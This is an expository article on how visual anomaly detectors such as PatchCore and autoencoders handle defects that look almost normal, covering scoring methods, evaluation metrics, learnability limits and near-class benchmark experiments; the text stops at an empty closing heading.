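# How well visual anomaly detectors find defects that look almost normal

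## How detectors learn from good products, and what "almost normal" means

Visual anomaly detection is the automatic search for images, or regions of images, that differ from a set of normal ones. Researchers also apply it to medical scans and road scenes, but much of the work concerns factory inspection, where a camera photographs each product and software decides which ones to set aside. In this field, a "normal" image is an image of a defect-free item, and the word does not refer to the normal distribution in statistics.

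Take a factory that presses pills. It can photograph thousands of good pills in a day, but bad ones are scarce, and collecting more of them helps less than one might hope. Bergmann (2022), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization for Visual Quality Inspection*, points out that modern production lines make few errors and that nobody can list in advance all the ways in which a product may go wrong. One production dataset that Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, used contains more than 20 types of defect. An ordinary classifier, which needs plenty of good and bad examples, would learn the chips and stains of the past and might pass next month's new fault. The usual choice is therefore a normal-only detector, also called a one-class detector, which trains on normal images alone. (Many papers call such systems "unsupervised". Baitieva and colleagues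 find the word misleading, since somebody still has to sort the good parts from the bad before training.)

After training, the detector gives every new image an anomaly score, a number that rises as the image differs more from the training images. Most detectors first score each pixel or small region, then take the highest score as the image's score. The factory picks a threshold and sets aside every pill that scores above it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an image $x$ as an anomaly if $p^+(x) \le \tau$, where $p^+$ is the probability density of normal images and $\tau$ is a small cutoff. Nobody knows $p^+$ for photographs of pills, so detectors use the anomaly score instead.

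The factory also has to choose the threshold without a decent sample of bad pills. Bergmann estimates the threshold from good images held back from training. The simplest rule takes the highest pixel score in those images, so a single odd pixel on a good pill can push the threshold too high to catch real defects. Softer rules let a small percentage of normal pixels exceed the threshold, or tolerate falsely flagged regions up to a certain area. All these rules put the threshold near the top of the range of scores for good pills, and a faint defect that scores inside that range goes undetected. Whether faint defects score inside that range depends on how the detector computes the score.

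### How detectors compute the score

The best-known method compares each new image with a store of normal ones. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which starts from a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network turns each small region of an image into a vector, called a patch feature. PatchCore keeps the patch features of the good images in a memory bank $M$, finds the nearest stored neighbour of every patch $p$ in a test image, and bases the image's score on the largest of these distances, $\max_{p}\min_{m\in M}\lVert p-m\rVert$, so a single odd patch can flag the image. The features come from the middle layers of the network, because the last layers lose local detail and suit ImageNet's categories better than factory parts. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop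 Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), which uses a version of PatchCore as its baseline, reports that 200 to 300 training images yield about 200,000 vectors. PatchCore reduces this number by repeatedly keeping the vector farthest from those already kept, so that rare kinds of good surface stay in the bank.

Other detectors try to reproduce the image, or its features, and measure the error. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. After training on good pills, it should rebuild a cracked pill without the crack, so subtracting the output from the input leaves the crack. Bergmann explains that if the code is too short, the network blurs good pills and causes false alarms, but if it is too long, the network may copy the crack. Teacher-student detectors predict features instead of pixels. *Uninformed Students* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues,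 2019) trained several "student" networks to match the output of a pretrained "teacher" network on good images only. Each pixel's score adds how far the students' average output is from the teacher's to how much the students differ from one another. Both should grow where the image contains something absent from the training images.

Engineers can also make up for the lack of defective examples by creating artificial defects, called synthetic anomalies, and training a classifier to separate them from normal data. Among the systems that Baitieva and colleagues tested, DRAEM builds its defects from a separate collection of texture images. SimpleNet adds random noise to patch features instead of altering images. GLASS creates anomalies in both images and features, which helps with defects that lie close to the normal data. All three rely on a boundary between good products and artificial defects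 to catch real defects too. This is less likely to work when the real defect is fainter than any of the artificial ones.

### Close in what sense?

A near-distribution anomaly differs only slightly from normal images. Its opposite is a far anomaly, such as a picture of a car among pictures of dogs. "Slightly" has at least three meanings in this literature, and researchers often don't say which one they mean.

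Most simply, "almost normal" means that the defect changes few pixels. A hairline crack alters a tiny part of a photograph of a pill, and preprocessing can make that part smaller still. The 2026 version of PatchCore works on images of 224 × 224 pixels and extracts 784 patch features from each, or one for every eight pixels in each direction. If the original photograph was 1,024 pixels wide, resizing it to 224 makes a four-pixel-wide crack less than one pixel wide.

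Closeness can also mean a small distance in feature space, which is what detectors like PatchCore measure. Bergmann and colleagues explain one way a real defect can end up close to normal. Each feature summarises a square region of the image, called its receptive field. If the defect fills only a small part of that square, the feature mostly describes the good surface around it, so the student networks predict it well and the anomaly score stays low. The effect depends on the size of the square. On images of wood, their detector's score for covering the defects (AU-PRO, defined below) was 0.943 out of 1 with squares 17 pixels wide and 0.725 with squares 65 pixels wide. On transistors, the larger squares did better, scoring 0.701 against 0.540. Because a defect's distance from normal depends on the network, calling it "near in feature space" means little without naming the network.

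An anomaly can also be close to normal in meaning. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the standard test, in which a detector trained on dogs has to flag a car, with a harder one in which it has to flag a fox. Ruff and colleagues call such anomalies semantic, because the object belongs to another category. They call a cut in a carpet a low-level or sensory anomaly, because only texture or edges differ. Most factory defects are sensory, because a damaged product, such as a cracked pill, still belongs to the same category.

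An image can easily be almost normal in one of these senses but not in another. Ruff and colleagues show a white cat that is more similar, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to the other cats in the picture. Bergmann describes the reverse case, in which an autoencoder's output is misaligned with its input by a few pixels. The two look almost the same to a person, but the pixel errors along the edges are large.

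A defect can also change many pixels and still have nearly normal features. In the teacher-student experiments, a network whose features each covered a 17-pixel square accurately outlined a small scratch on a capsule but had trouble with a capsule whose printed label was missing, although the missing print covers far more pixels. This is likely because each small square of blank capsule resembles the blank parts of good capsules, even though no good capsule has that much blank surface in that place. Bergmann calls defects that break this kind of rule logical anomalies, which also include a permitted part in a forbidden position.

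An experiment with dogs and foxes is therefore evidence about closeness of meaning. The results may also hold for hairline cracks, but showing that requires a separate argument or, better, a separate experiment.

### Changes that should not raise an alarm

If the pill factory replaces a lamp, every new photograph will differ slightly from the training images over its whole surface, even though the pills are no worse. This is a normal shift, meaning a harmless change in normal images between training and use. Ruff and colleagues mention lighting and recording devices from different manufacturers as typical causes. The new lamp may well change more pixels than the crack does, but only the crack should raise an alarm.

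Standard statistical vocabulary does not separate defects from harmless changes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, where new categories appear, from covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the categories stay the same. A scratch on a pill and a new lamp are both covariate shifts. The scratch is a defect because it violates the factory's standard for an acceptable pill, and a detector trained only on normal images can learn that standard only from the variation those images happen to contain. Rare but acceptable items raise a similar problem. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) gives the example of a zebra among horses, which is an anomaly, and a Falabella, a very small breed of horse, which is only unusual. A detector can easily give both a high anomaly score.

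Baitieva and colleagues attribute current detectors' weakness under such changes to their basic design, which flags minimal deviations from the training data. They also describe a trade-off in PatchCore, whose middle-layer features make it more robust to changed conditions but worse at finding small defects. A factory therefore needs to know whether a detector that finds faint defects under one fixed lamp still works when the lighting changes, which is why the benchmark MVTec AD 2 varies the lighting on purpose. If the new lamp raises the scores of good pills above the score of the cracked one, no single threshold can accept the good pills and reject the cracked one.

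Much of the research on subtle differences comes from a neighbouring field, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An OOD input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data. A cracked pill fits that definition, and Roth and colleagues describe inspection as an OOD problem. In practice, though, the tasks differ. Yang and colleagues explain that OOD detection usually starts from labelled classes, and the system has to sort inputs into those classes while rejecting any that belong to none of them. Anomaly detection treats all the normal data as a single class. Mirzae and colleagues give the example of cars as the normal data, where an OOD detector is trained with a label for each car's type and an anomaly detector is trained without them. They describe these labels as extremely helpful for judging uncertainty.

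The difference limits what one field can borrow from the other. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that covers both, notes that anomaly detectors can handle OOD tasks by ignoring the class labels, but that OOD methods do not apply to MVTec AD, the most widely used inspection benchmark. OOD researchers mostly hope that a model will tolerate covariate shift, whereas in inspection the defect itself is usually a covariate shift, which the detector has to flag. Good results on "near-OOD" inputs are therefore weak evidence that a method will find faint defects on a single product.

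### What the common metrics measure, and what they can hide

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal example. Guessing gives 50%. Because AUROC averages over all anomalies, it can be high even when the detector fails completely on a small group of them. For example, if 95 of 100 bad pills are badly broken and outscore every good pill, while the other 5 have hairline cracks and score just like good ones, the AUROC is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 97.5%.

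PG2, the share of good parts that pass when the threshold lets through 2% of the bad ones, better reflects a factory's costs. In the same example, two of the five cracked pills may slip through, so the threshold has to be low enough to catch the other three. About half of the good pills then land above it, which makes PG2 roughly 50%. Similar and wider gaps between AUROC and PG2 occur with real data. On VAD, the production dataset with more than 20 defect types, Baitieva and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88.0% for PatchCore and a PG2 of 16.5%, which means that about five good parts in six would go to a human inspector. PG2 doesn't reflect which defects are in the 2% of bad parts allowed through. If only two of the 100 bad pills had cracks, the detector could miss both and still reach a PG2 of 100%.

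Both scores are calculated on whole images, although AUROC can also be calculated on pixels. Pixel AUROC suffers from an imbalance, since only 2.7% of the pixels in MVTec AD's test images belong to defects, and one large defect can outweigh many small ones. AU-PRO corrects for defect size by giving each defect region equal weight. At each threshold, it measures the share of each region that the detector marks and averages these shares. It then averages the result over false-positive rates from zero to a limit, usually 0.3.

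AU-PRO can hide false alarms. With 2.7% of pixels defective, a detector at a false-positive rate of 0.3 marks about eleven good pixels for every defective one, even if it finds every defect completely. At the stricter limit of 0.05, nearly two in three marked pixels are still false alarms. Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AUPIMO*. On the pill images of MVTec AD, the best detector they compared reached a pixel AUROC of 98.7% and an AU-PRO of 96.7%, yet it gave at least one good pill higher anomaly scores than a defective one.

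Pixel average precision (P-AP) is much more sensitive to false alarms, such as a halo around a small defect. It ranks all pixels by score and averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are defective, and recall is the share of defective pixels that are marked. Because P-AP counts pixels rather than defects, a detector can score well while missing most defects. Suppose a test set contains one stain of 10,000 pixels and nine cracks of 100 pixels each. A detector that ranks the stain's pixels first and misses every crack finds 92% of the defective pixels with no false alarms, so its P-AP is above 91% even though it misses nine of the ten defects.

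## What mathematics says about small deviations

In the example of the 100 bad pills, AUROC and PG2 diverged because the detector could not detect five of them. They also diverge when every defect is equally hard to find. Suppose a detector's scores for good pills follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for cracked pills follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. The difference between a random cracked pill's score and a random good pill's score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. To let through only 2% of the cracked pills, the threshold must be 2.05 standard deviations below their mean, so PG2 is $\Phi(d-2.05)$.

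| Gap $d$ | AUROC | PG2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% |
| 2 | 92% | 48% |
| 1 | 76% | 15% |

With a gap of 2, the detector ranks 92 of every 100 pairs correctly, but the factory would still have to set aside more than half of its good pills to catch 98% of the cracked ones.

Real scores can be worse than this model suggests. PatchCore's AUROC on the VAD production data corresponds to a gap of about 1.7, for which the model predicts a PG2 of 35%. Baitieva and colleagues measured 16.5%, about half that. One likely reason is that VAD mixes easy defects with some much harder ones, as in the example of the 100 pills.

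*Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection* (2026) applies the same reasoning to detectors that reconstruct features. If the spread of the scores stays fixed, AUROC rises with the gap between the average reconstruction errors on normal and abnormal images. The condition is needed because doubling every score doubles the gap without changing AUROC.

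Whether an overlap between normal and anomalous scores can be removed depends on where it arises. If large receptive fields are hiding a small crack, a network with smaller ones may separate the scores. But if the crack is on the underside of a pill, a good pill could have produced the same photograph, and any detector gives identical photographs identical scores. Better features can't help, although a second camera might. Resizing can create the same problem if it erases the crack before the image reaches the detector. Similar object classes, such as dogs and foxes, may also overlap in this way, though how much they do has to be measured.

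When the distributions of normal and anomalous images overlap, no detector can avoid errors entirely. If $f_{in}$ and $f_{out}$ are the densities of normal and anomalous images, and $\alpha$ is the share of anomalies among the items inspected, the lowest possible error rate is $\int \min\{(1-\alpha)f_{in},\,\alpha f_{out}\}$. The rule that achieves it gives each image its more probable label. When defects are rare, this rule is nearly useless to a factory. If each image were a single score distributed as in the bottom row of the table, and 1% of pills were cracked, the rule would flag only scores above 5.1 and catch about one cracked pill in 47,000. A factory that wants to catch more has to accept more errors overall, nearly all of them false alarms.

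### What good examples alone can guarantee

Even if good and bad images never overlap, a normal-only detector has to find the border between them without seeing any bad ones. Learning theorists study whether any method can be guaranteed to do this, using the standard of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability.

Call a pair of distributions, $D_{in}$ for normal images and $D_{out}$ for anomalies, a domain. The learner sees samples from $D_{in}$ only and produces a rule $h$ that accepts or rejects each image. The rule's risk is

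$$R(h) = (1-\alpha)R_{in}(h) + \alpha R_{out}(h),$$

where $R_{in}$ is the share of normal images it rejects and $R_{out}$ is the share of anomalies it accepts. A collection of domains is learnable if some algorithm and some sample size $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ work for every domain in it. "Work" means that after $N$ normal examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm's rule has a risk within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. The demanding part is "every domain". The same algorithm has to cope with whichever defects the world supplies.

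*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can learn out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for the collection of all domains, apart from trivial cases. The paper treats one-class detection as the special case of OOD detection with a single normal class, so its results also cover inspection.

The first obstacle is overlap, where some images could be either good or bad. Fang and colleagues require the learner to succeed for every value of $\alpha$, because it isn't known in advance how common anomalies will be. The best rule accepts the ambiguous images when anomalies are very rare and rejects them when anomalies are very common. The training images are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the rules. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025)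 uses a milder definition that fixes $\alpha$ in advance. Some collections with overlap then become learnable, but only in the sense that the learner gets close to the error floor.

Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility theorem for domains in which normal and anomalous images never overlap, provided the learner chooses from rules of limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri still got a negative result after removing that restriction and letting the number of samples depend on the distribution, which they call non-uniform learnability.

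Garov and Chaudhuri compare two domains. In the first, normal data fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. In the second, the normal data leave a tiny gap that contains a single anomaly. If the gap is 0.00001 wide, 1,000 samples from the full interval will all miss it 99% of the time, so the learner usually can't tell the two domains apart. The gap could be anywhere. A learner that accepts the unseen space between its samples will miss the anomaly in some of these domains, but rejecting that space means rejecting almost all future normal data. Garov and Chaudhuri show that every learner has an expected risk of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in some domain. With 1% of items defective, that is 0.99%, slightly below the 1% risk of passing every item uninspected.

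Fang and colleagues do prove a guarantee for cases where the number of possible inputs is finite and the learner can choose almost any rule. Digital photographs meet the first condition, but there are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a learner that relies on having seen the important ones is useless in a factory.

A useful guarantee needs an assumption about how anomalies relate to normal data. The simplest is separation, which says that every anomaly lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible normal example. The learner can then draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example and accept anything inside a ball. It never accepts an anomaly, so its only errors are false alarms on normal items far from any training example. (PatchCore does something similar with patch features, with its threshold in the place of $\tau$.)

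Garov and Chaudhuri count how many examples this takes when the normal data have a diameter below $R$ in $n$ dimensions:

1. Cut the region that holds the normal data into small cubes with diagonal $\tau$. Fewer than $M=(2\sqrt n\,R/\tau)^n$ cubes are enough.
2. One training example in a cube is enough for the learner to accept the whole cube.
3. Ignore every cube that holds less than $\varepsilon/M$ of the normal data. Together these cubes hold less than $\varepsilon$.
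4. The chance that $N$ examples all miss a given remaining cube is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N/M}$, so the chance that they miss any of them is at most $Me^{-\varepsilon N/M}$.
5. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives $N=(M/\varepsilon)\ln(M/\delta)$. (The formula printed in the paper has $\ln(M/\varepsilon)$, which leaves out $\delta$.)

$M$ grows as the deviations to be detected get smaller. With $R=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the bound on the number of cubes is 800 in two dimensions and about $10^{18}$ in ten. Halving $\tau$ multiplies the bound by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. Neural-network features often have hundreds of dimensions. Real images are probably much less spread out than the bound allows for, so it isn't a practical estimate of how many pills to photograph. It does show how quickly the sample size needed for the guarantee grows as defects get closer to normal. If the normal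 data have no known limit on their diameter, no fixed $N$ is enough, because there could always be more kinds of good product than the sample contains.

Hölder continuity is an alternative assumption for anomalies that can come arbitrarily close to normal data. A density $f$ is Hölder continuous if $|f(x)-f(y)|\le C|x-y|^\gamma$ for known constants $C$ and $\gamma$, so it can't jump. Suppose the anomalies have such a density and never coincide with normal data. Their density is then zero at every normal point and at most $Cr^\gamma$ at a distance $r$ from it, so the learner can accept small cells around its training examples and let in very few anomalies. If the condition holds for the normal data instead, normal examples become sparse close to the anomalies. The learner can then keep only the cells that contain plenty of examples, though this rejects rare but acceptable items, such as the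 Falabella among the horses.

Either way, the assumption is about how many anomalies lie near the border, and the detector may still miss an individual faint defect. If most of a factory's defects are hairline cracks that barely change the image, their density rises steeply near the normal data. $C$ is then large, the cells have to be tiny, and the learner needs far more examples.

All of these are worst-case results, in which an opponent may choose the hardest domain. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data are easier than the worst case, which seems right. The theorems therefore don't predict how often PatchCore will miss a crack, but they do rule out a guarantee based on defect-free images alone, however many the factory collects. Fang and colleagues say their theory supports detection when the anomalous images clearly differ from the normal ones in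 both category and style, but an image of a hairline crack differs in neither.

### Why a distant anomaly can be harder than a near one

The separation result measures difficulty by distance, but for detectors that score by reconstruction, an anomaly doesn't always get easier to find as it moves away from the normal data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, revisit a proof of this that starts from principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that summarises data by the directions in which they vary most.

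Let each example be a row of $n$ numbers, centred so that the average is zero. PCA finds $k$ directions, with $k<n$, and puts them in the columns of a matrix $V$. The directions have length one and are at right angles to one another, so $V^TV$ is the identity matrix $I$. The code of an example $x$ is $xV$, its reconstruction is $xVV^T$, and the anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the two versions of $x$. The proof then constructs an anomaly that gets a score of zero:

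1. Pick any code $c$ and let $a=cV^T$. This point lies on the flat surface (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that the $k$ directions span.
2. Its reconstruction is $aVV^T=cV^TVV^T=cV^T=a$, because $V^TV=I$. The error is exactly zero.
3. To get away from a training example $x$, start at its reconstruction $xVV^T$ and move along the surface by $cV^T$. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from $x$ is $\lVert x-xVV^T\rVert^2+\lVert cV^T\rVert^2$. The second term can be as large as one likes.
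4. To get away from all the training examples at once, start at the outer edge of their reconstructions and move outwards.

The same proof covers an autoencoder with one linear encoding layer and one linear decoding layer. At its optimum, the encoder is $VC$ and the decoder is $C^{-1}V^T$ for some invertible matrix $C$ (unrelated to the Hölder constant), so their product is again $VV^T$.

Bouman and Heskes illustrate the problem with normal data on the line through $(1,1)$. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code learns the whole line, even if the data only run from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$. The point $(10,10)$ is then nearly 13 units from the closest normal example, but it lies on the line, so the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. The point $(0.1,-0.1)$ is only 0.14 units from the closest normal example, but the autoencoder reconstructs it as $(0,0)$. Its error is therefore above zero,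 which gives it a higher anomaly score than both the distant point and all the normal data.

Near anomalies can still be hard to detect. The nearby point stands out only because the normal data in this example have no scatter across the line. If they typically strayed from it by 0.2, an error of 0.14 would be unremarkable. For any detector that projects a point onto a surface containing the normal data, the reconstruction error, measured as a distance, can't exceed the distance to the nearest normal example. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, derive a version of this inequality for normal data that form several groups. A small deviation therefore always produces a small error, but a large deviation can also produce one.

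So direction matters as well as distance. *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (2026) bases its method on the explicit assumption that defects move an image mostly at right angles to the surface on which normal images lie. That seems plausible for a scratch, which adds something that no good product has, but less so for a pill slightly larger than the factory allows, if good pills already vary in size.

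Bouman and Heskes then checked whether nonlinear autoencoders behave better. They first trained small networks on two-dimensional data, with 100 points per cluster. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, reconstructed some areas well outside the data almost perfectly. In one case, the error there was lower than in much of the area the normal data occupied. This happens because no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear one. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off, did better on a single cluster, but with two clusters they left a band of low error between them.

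In the image experiment, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST. They then searched for codes with a low error and decoded them. One decoded image shared some features with the training digits but was clearly none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A network trained on 0 and 1 produced a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest training error was 1.61. Another area of low error contained slanting 1s, which are acceptable.

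This proves that such images exist, but it gives little indication of how often a real anomaly is one of them, because Bouman and Heskes were looking for failures and used images generated by the decoder itself. They also report that whether the problem appeared depended on the choice of digits, the random starting point and even the training epoch. This is a problem for a factory that has no defective examples to test whether its own network is affected.

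Yamaç and colleagues give some idea of how often this happens. They rebuilt the same autoencoder, again with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, and tested it on the other handwritten digits. Its AUROC was 86.6%, so it worked, but not well. In their larger version of the network, 8s had large reconstruction errors and 1s had small ones, probably because the strokes that make up a 4 or a 7 are enough to draw a 1.

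In another of their experiments, the anomalies scored lower than the normal images. They trained a variational autoencoder, a type that keeps its codes close to a simple distribution, on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Its squared error on the most blurred images was roughly a ninth of its error on sharp images. Its average AUROC across seven blur tests was 13.3%, far worse than guessing. The network reproduced smooth content better than fine detail, so blurring made the images easier to reconstruct. A defect that wipes out texture, such as a worn patch on a fabric, could plausibly lower the anomaly score in the same way.

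### Does a small enough code prevent copying?

A popular explanation for these failures is the "identity shortcut" (many papers write "identical shortcut"). Training rewards the network for matching its output to its input, which it can do perfectly by copying everything, including defects. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) supports this explanation by comparing one network for all product categories with a separate network for each. The shared network had a smaller reconstruction error but much worse detection. With separate networks, detection kept improving as the error fell, so good reconstruction doesn't always come from copying.

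Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) reply in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that a small code makes the shortcut impossible. Suppose linear layers compress $D$ features into a code of $k$ numbers and then expand it back to $D$. To copy every input, the two weight matrices must multiply to the $D\times D$ identity matrix. This imposes $D^2$ equations on $2Dk$ unknown weights, and Cai and colleagues conclude that copying is impossible if $k<D/2$. Counting equations is a loose argument, but copying is in fact impossible for any $k<D$, because the product of the two matrices has rank at most $k$ and the identity has rank $D$.

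The reply is correct, but it only rules out copying every input. The autoencoder on the line through $(1,1)$ compresses two numbers into one, so it can't copy the whole plane, but it still copies $(10,10)$. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code for their digit experiments partly to keep the network from copying every input, but they still found anomalies that it reconstructed well. Cai and colleagues themselves observed that networks with small codes reconstruct some abnormal regions.

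They therefore add a second condition, from information theory. The code should carry all the information in normal images and none of the extra information that a defect adds. Training on normal images enforces only the first part, so they recommend shrinking the code until it has just enough room for the information in normal images. They tested this on four sets of medical images by varying the code from 128 numbers down to one. On RSNA, a set of chest X-rays, AUROC rose from 60.5% with 128 numbers to 72.9% with four, then fell to 66.5% with one. On a set of brain tumour scans, the best size was 32, with an AUROC of 87.1%, compared with 36.6% for a single number. The best sizes for the other two sets were 4 and 16.

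These results fit Bergmann's warning that a code can be too short as well as too long. When Yamaç and colleagues lengthened the digit autoencoder's code from two numbers to nine, AUROC rose from 86.6% to 89.3%. In their account, a network with too long a code also learns to reconstruct mixtures of the normal groups, while one with too short a code keeps only the features the groups share.

Nobody has a reliable way to find the right code size in advance. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors on medical images, notes that existing approaches pick the best configuration from test results. That requires a labelled test set, which a factory with only good pills doesn't have. Even a factory with some bad pills would be tuning the code to past defects.

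More recent designs combine a restricted code with other measures. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) uses a low-rank bottleneck to stop the network from copying every input, but treats this as insufficient and also adds noise to widen the gap between normal and abnormal errors. *BoRAD* (2026) requires the code to keep what is specific to each product category and to stop copying from dominating the reconstruction. These aims are sensible, but neither design removes the basic difficulty that the training data contain no defects from which the network could learn what not to copy.

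Even an ideal autoencoder, which removed every defect and changed nothing else, would produce much smaller errors for faint defects than for obvious ones, because the squared error at each pixel would be the square of the defect's contrast. A crack with a tenth of another crack's contrast would produce a hundredth of the error, which can be hard to distinguish from the small reconstruction errors that real networks make on good surfaces. Collin (2024), in *Anomaly detection in industrial vision with convolutional autoencoders*, reports this weakness with low-contrast defects and looks for alternatives, including one that compares the network's internal activations for the input and the reconstruction instead of their pixels.

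### One weak patch among hundreds

PatchCore doesn't have the autoencoder's problem with distant anomalies, since a point like $(10,10)$ would be far from everything in its memory bank. It has difficulty with small defects partly because it scores each image by its highest-scoring patch.

Suppose an image has 784 patches, as in the 2026 version of PatchCore, and that on a good pill their scores are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is below $m$ with probability $\Phi(m)^{784}$. Setting this to one half gives a median maximum of about 3.1. So a typical good pill has a patch that scores more than three standard deviations above the mean by chance.

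If a crack raises the average score of one patch by 3, a detector that compared only that patch with the same patch on good pills would have an AUROC of 98%, as in the table. But the image score is the maximum over all patches, so the cracked patch has to score higher than the highest-scoring of hundreds of ordinary ones. Under the same assumptions, the AUROC for whole images is only about 68%. If the crack raises the patch's score by 2, the AUROC drops from 92% for the patch alone to about 55% for the whole image, which is close to guessing. The image AUROC reaches 97% only when the crack raises the patch's score by 5.

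The threshold shows the same effect. It must be about 3.8 to pass 95% of good pills, and a patch whose score averages 3 exceeds that only about one time in five.

A finer grid makes this slightly worse. With 3,136 patches, twice as many in each direction, the median maximum is about 3.5. But a crack then crosses more patches and fills a larger share of each patch it crosses, so a finer grid may still help overall. Experiments would have to test this.

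Patch scores are certainly not fully independent. Neighbouring patches share much of the same image area, so their scores rise and fall together and there are fewer chances for a high one. If 784 patches behaved like 100 independent ones, the median maximum would be about 2.5. Other departures from the model push the maximum up. Real scores needn't follow a bell curve, and some parts of a good product, such as edges or printed letters, may always score high. The figures are therefore only illustrative, but a weakly abnormal patch still has to score above the highest normal patch to stand out.

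Averaging the patch scores would be no better for a small crack, because a rise of 3 in one patch moves the average of all 784 patches by only about a tenth of its standard deviation. Averaging helps with faint defects that cover the whole pill, such as a slight discolouration. If every patch score rises by 0.2, the average moves by 5.6 standard deviations and separates good pills from bad almost perfectly, while the maximum ranks the bad pill above the good one in only about two pairs out of three. However, a new lamp can also raise every patch score a little, so a detector that averages would be more likely to reject good pills after the change.

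## Experiments that use similar object classes as anomalies

The calculations above assume a gap between normal and anomalous scores. Measuring that gap requires many anomalous images, and real defects are scarce, so researchers often use images from classification datasets instead. In a class-split test, they train the detector only on one class, which they treat as normal, and use other classes as anomalies. A common choice is CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. In the standard version, a detector trained on cats must distinguish new cat photographs from those of the other nine classes. The researchers repeat this with each class as normal and average the ten AUROCs.

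Using similar object classes as anomalies takes little effort and gives researchers some control over difficulty, since they can pick anomalies that resemble the normal class. They control how similar the classes are in meaning, as with dogs and foxes.

### Where the near tests came from

In *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) distinguished between related and unrelated classes. They trained small networks on the handwritten digits 2, 6 and 7, then tested them on other digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs and random noise. One network was trained to place images of the same digit close together. It kept the house numbers, photographs and noise fairly well away from the known digits, but it placed 5s, 9s and 1s too close to them.

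The terms "near OOD" and "far OOD" became popular after Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that near cases are more common in practice. For instance, unusual combinations of diseases occur more often in a medical system's inputs than data from a completely broken sensor. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them separately on each class of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also ranked those classes by "confusion log probability", which estimates how easily a classifier confuses the outliers with the normal classes. Leopards rank as near because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs, while oranges and oak trees rank as far.

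Separating CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images became the standard test for anomalies that resemble the normal data. Before *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021), the best AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the normal data was about 85%, while several methods came close to 99% when the anomalies were house numbers. Fort and colleagues used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large labelled collection. They trained it further on the CIFAR-100 labels, then scored each test image by its distance from the nearest class. The AUROC rose to 96%. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, it was 98.5%.

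Much of this progress came from the earlier training. Fort and colleagues got an AUROC of 88.8% with a transformer whose earlier training used no labels, compared with 93.1% for one that had seen labels and classified CIFAR-100 about equally well. They also tried the task themselves, picking out the CIFAR-10 images from mixed screens, and reached about 96%. They had never studied the dataset's training images, but they already knew what frogs and trucks look like, which they compare to the familiarity a network gains from a broad training collection. A factory can't count on this familiarity, because a network that has probably seen many foxes before it has to flag one is unlikely to have seen a new fault in a particular pill.

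Even with an AUROC of 96%, Fort and colleagues' best detector wrongly flagged 18.7% of the normal images when set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Some of these errors come from wrong labels. The CIFAR-10 images that the detector scored as most normal included a fox labelled as a cat, a kangaroo labelled as a deer and a tractor labelled as a truck. The classes also overlap. CIFAR-10's automobiles include vans that would fit CIFAR-100's "bus" class, and its trucks look much like CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. Fort and colleagues say that this overlap limits any model. *FlowCon* (2024) describes the CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 test as a mixture of near and far anomalies, and most CIFAR-100 classes, such as oranges, look little like CIFAR-10's cats or ships.

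### One normal class and its closest neighbour

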